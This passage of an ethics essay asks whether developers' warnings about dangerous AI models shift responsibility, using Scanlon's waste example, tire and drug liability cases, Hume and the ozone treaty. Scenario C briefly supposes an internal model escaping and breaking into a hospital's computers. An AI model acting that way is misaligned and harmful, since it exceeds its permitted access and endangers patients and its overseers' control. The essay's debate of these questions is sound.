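The waste example suggests three conditions that a warning must meet before the person who receives it becomes responsible for what happens to her:

- She understands it. Walker didn't, because the message never reached him. Understanding also takes some maturity. Scanlon thinks a long-term contract shouldn't bind a fourteen-year-old who signed it without an adult's guidance, because people that age so often choose badly.
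- She has a tolerable way to avoid the danger. Staying indoors while the trucks pass is easy. If the dust were going to hang over the town for ten years, "stay indoors" would be useless advice.
- The risk was justified to begin with. The officials had to move the waste to protect the water supply. If a man announces that he will fire a rifle down the main street at noon, everyone can understand him and stay away, but a shopper who forgets and gets shot still has every right to complain.

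Even a warning that meets all three conditions affects only the complaint of the person who received it. If Curious carried the dust home on her clothes and it hurt her baby, nobody could answer the baby's complaint by pointing out that the mother had been warned.

In Scenario A, a malicious user makes a biological weapon with a model's help. The attacker understands what the model can do, which makes him responsible for the attack but does not weaken his victims' complaint against the developer. Even if the victims had read and understood an announcement about the model, they could have been sure of avoiding the virus only by living in isolation, so the warning fails the second condition.

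Whether it meets the third depends on what the dangerous ability is for. Faster vaccine research might justify some risk, but not the risk of giving the ability to anonymous users if the developer could limit it to laboratories it had checked.

In Scenario B, the attack on a power grid, a warning can shift some responsibility to the utility. Its engineers can understand a specific alert and act on it at a modest cost, and the ability that makes the model dangerous also helps defenders find flaws. If the utility does nothing for six months, it deserves much of the blame.

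But this only divides the blame between two companies. A man at home on a ventilator didn't receive the warning and couldn't have secured the grid.

In Scenario C, an internal model breaks into a hospital's computers. A phone call during the intrusion would meet the first two conditions reasonably well, though turning ambulances away has its own drawbacks.

The third condition is the main problem. The hospital benefits little or not at all from the developer's internal research, and the developer could probably have run the model in a more secure environment. The call is still urgent, but it doesn't excuse the escape, just as promptly calling the neighbors wouldn't excuse officials who had carelessly spilled the waste.

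### Being warned is not agreeing

A patient who signs a consent form gives the surgeon permission to operate. If she had refused, he would have had to stop. If a surgeon told her he was going to take out her appendix and then did so without her permission, he would have warned her but still committed an assault.

The residents in Scanlon's example are closer to the second patient. The officials told them when the trucks were coming but didn't ask for their permission. Scanlon doesn't need their agreement, because he justifies the operation by its purpose and the care the officials took. So a developer can't use his argument if the risk serves no comparable purpose or the developer has taken much less care.

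People who hear about a risk and carry on as before haven't necessarily accepted it, though a company might argue that they have. David Hume answered a similar argument about governments in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). Some philosophers had claimed that people consent to their rulers by staying in the country. Hume compared people who stay to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Staying on board doesn't show that the man accepts the captain's authority. Someone who lives in a world with powerful AI models has even less of a choice, because they can't move somewhere without them.

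Users come closer to consenting than the general public does, since they can decline to open an account. But a user who accepts a developer's terms of service has the authority to accept risks only for himself, not a risk of infection for his neighbors.

### A warning and a safer design

Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch truck tire onto a 16.5-inch wheel rim when the tire exploded and injured him. A label on the tire, in red and yellow, warned never to do this and showed a worker flying through the air. It also warned never to lean over the tire while inflating it, which Martinez was doing.

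He had a partial explanation. He had just taken a 16-inch tire off the same rim, so he assumed the rim was 16 inches too. His employer had not provided a working tire-mounting machine.

His family argued that Goodrich should have used a stronger bead, the bundle of steel wire that holds a tire to its rim. Competitors had adopted the stronger bead by the early 1980s, and Goodrich began using it in some truck tires in 1991, a year after making this one. A jury found for the family, who had not claimed that the label was inadequate.

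In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the tire company argued on appeal that a tire is not defective if it is safe for anyone who follows the warning. An older Restatement supported this argument, but the Texas Supreme Court rejected it and upheld the award of compensation, though not punitive damages. The court relied on comment l to section 2 of the newer product liability Restatement, which generally requires a reasonable safer design if a warning would leave "a significant residuum" of the risk. If no reasonable design would avoid the risk, an adequate warning is normally enough.

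Comment l gives three reasons why warnings fail, and each matches a person in the waste example. A warning may not reach some users, as with Walker. Others may be inattentive, like the man exercising in his yard. And some, like Curious, may not be motivated enough to obey it.

The comment gives the example of a worker who loses his balance while jumping onto the back step of a moving garbage truck and gets his foot caught in the compactor. The truck had a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. He can still sue over the design, because a warning can't keep people from slipping and a guard might have protected his foot.

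The dissenting justices in Martinez's case thought the warning was so clear that no jury should have been allowed to call the tire defective. They also noted that few accidents had been reported with tires that carried this label. The majority agreed that this was relevant but said a jury should weigh the warning along with everything else. A good warning therefore counts in a company's favor, but it doesn't automatically defeat a claim that the product should have been safer.

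Some people want a less safe product because it is cheaper or more exciting. Ausness (2014), in *Danger Is My Business*, counts personal autonomy and consumer choice among the interests that can outweigh safety. These interests are a good reason to let adults buy motorcycles, and perhaps to let a novelist use a model that writes freely about violence. But they protect people's freedom to take risks with their own lives, and most of the people at risk in Scenarios A, B and C are strangers to the user.

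By the same reasoning, a developer that could block most requests for help with dangerous viruses, with little effect on ordinary users, can't justify leaving the filter out by publishing a frank report about the danger. The report would be a stronger justification if every workable filter also blocked most legitimate biology. Even then, the developer would have to consider whether to offer the ability at all.

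### From a warning to not selling

Catherine Lance took an appetite suppressant called Redux for several months in 1997. In 2004, doctors diagnosed her with pulmonary hypertension, a dangerous lung condition, and she died within a month. The drug's label had carried a bold-faced warning about that risk. Her mother sued the manufacturer, Wyeth, arguing that no warning could have been adequate because the drug was too dangerous for anyone to take. She expressly did not claim that the label's warning was inadequate in itself.

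Wyeth replied that a drug company could be liable only for impure drugs or inadequate warnings. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, Saylor (2014) rejected that limit, writing for a 4–2 majority of Pennsylvania's supreme court. That rejection was the basis for his continuum of duties, which runs from giving a warning to not selling the product.

The FDA had approved Redux, but Saylor accepted the argument that approval permits a company to sell a drug without obliging it to. He also refused to let Wyeth use the prescribing doctors' role to avoid responsibility. According to the mother, the doctors didn't know how dangerous the drug was, so they couldn't protect anyone.

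The ruling is narrower than it may sound. Wyeth had asked for a decision on the law alone, so the court had to assume the mother's allegations were true. Saylor acknowledged that Redux might not have been too dangerous for everyone, and that Wyeth might have acted carefully given what it knew at the time.

The test is also very hard to meet, because a company has to stop selling a drug only if it knows, or should know, that the drug is "too harmful to be used by anyone". Hardly any frontier model would meet it, since millions of people can safely use one to write letters or fix code.

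But the test suits drugs because the person who takes the risk also hopes to benefit. A patient with a severe illness may reasonably accept a dangerous drug. With a frontier model, one person may get the help while another catches the virus, so showing that the model is good for some users doesn't show that releasing it is fair to everyone else.

A developer that decides a warning isn't enough also has more options than Wyeth had short of complete withdrawal, the far end of Saylor's continuum. It can remove one ability, or offer that ability only to organizations it has checked, as Anthropic did with its flaw-finding model in Project Glasswing.

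### Can citizens decide together?

The best argument for warning people who cannot escape a risk is that they may be able to act together. In the waste example, no resident can cover the excavation alone. But if the officials announce their plan a month ahead, the residents can meet and vote to pay for a cover, which changes the case from Inform Everyone to Low Emissions.

A warning also treats the people at risk with respect. Scanlon's diner wanted to order for herself partly because it was her decision to make. If a company decides for everyone how much risk from AI is worth taking, and tells nobody, it treats the public as unfit to decide, even if it chooses wisely. Because the developer created the hazard, it has less standing than anyone to keep the decision to itself.

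The response to ozone depletion shows that this can work. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. No individual could solve that problem by switching products, but governments agreed in 1987 to limit the gases, and every country has since joined the treaty.

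Anyone who relies on this argument has to give citizens enough detail to make a decision. The 2023 statement on extinction risk told the public that the danger was serious, but not which abilities to regulate or which safeguards had failed. A legislator could do more with a report that a particular model helps amateurs make viruses and that the developer plans to release it in March. A company also can't use this argument if it warns the public and then lobbies against any law that would let the public act on the warning.

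Time is the biggest difficulty. A developer that announces a danger on Monday and releases the model on Friday has informed citizens without giving them any say in the decision. Thirteen years passed between the chemists' paper and the ozone treaty, while Anthropic expected rivals to match its flaw-finding model within six to twelve months. New York's AI law takes effect nine months after the governor signed its final amendments.

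The warning may still help governments decide about the next model. To justify releasing this one, the developer would have to wait long enough for a government to respond, or at least be willing to withdraw the model if a government objected. A developer can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights.

People in other countries have even less say. An engineered virus released in Ohio could reach Nairobi within days, but Kenyans can't vote in American elections or repeal California's laws. It is worth warning Kenya's government too, so that it could prepare hospitals and negotiate, but it has little power to stop an American developer from releasing a model. In the ozone negotiations, richer countries set up a fund to help poorer ones replace the gases that deplete the ozone layer. The case that AI risks are fair to people abroad would be stronger if they shared in the benefits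 and their government could bargain over the terms.

Future generations can't receive a warning. Under Voorhoeve's proposal, they are all in Walker's position, so the risk should be judged only by what happens to them. Citizens today can act as their trustees, and the ozone treaty will protect many people who were not alive to ask for it. But trustees can be selfish, and the benefits of a new model arrive now while some of its dangers may last for centuries. The people deciding should therefore be especially reluctant to accept irreversible harms, because those would take away their descendants' chance to choose differently.
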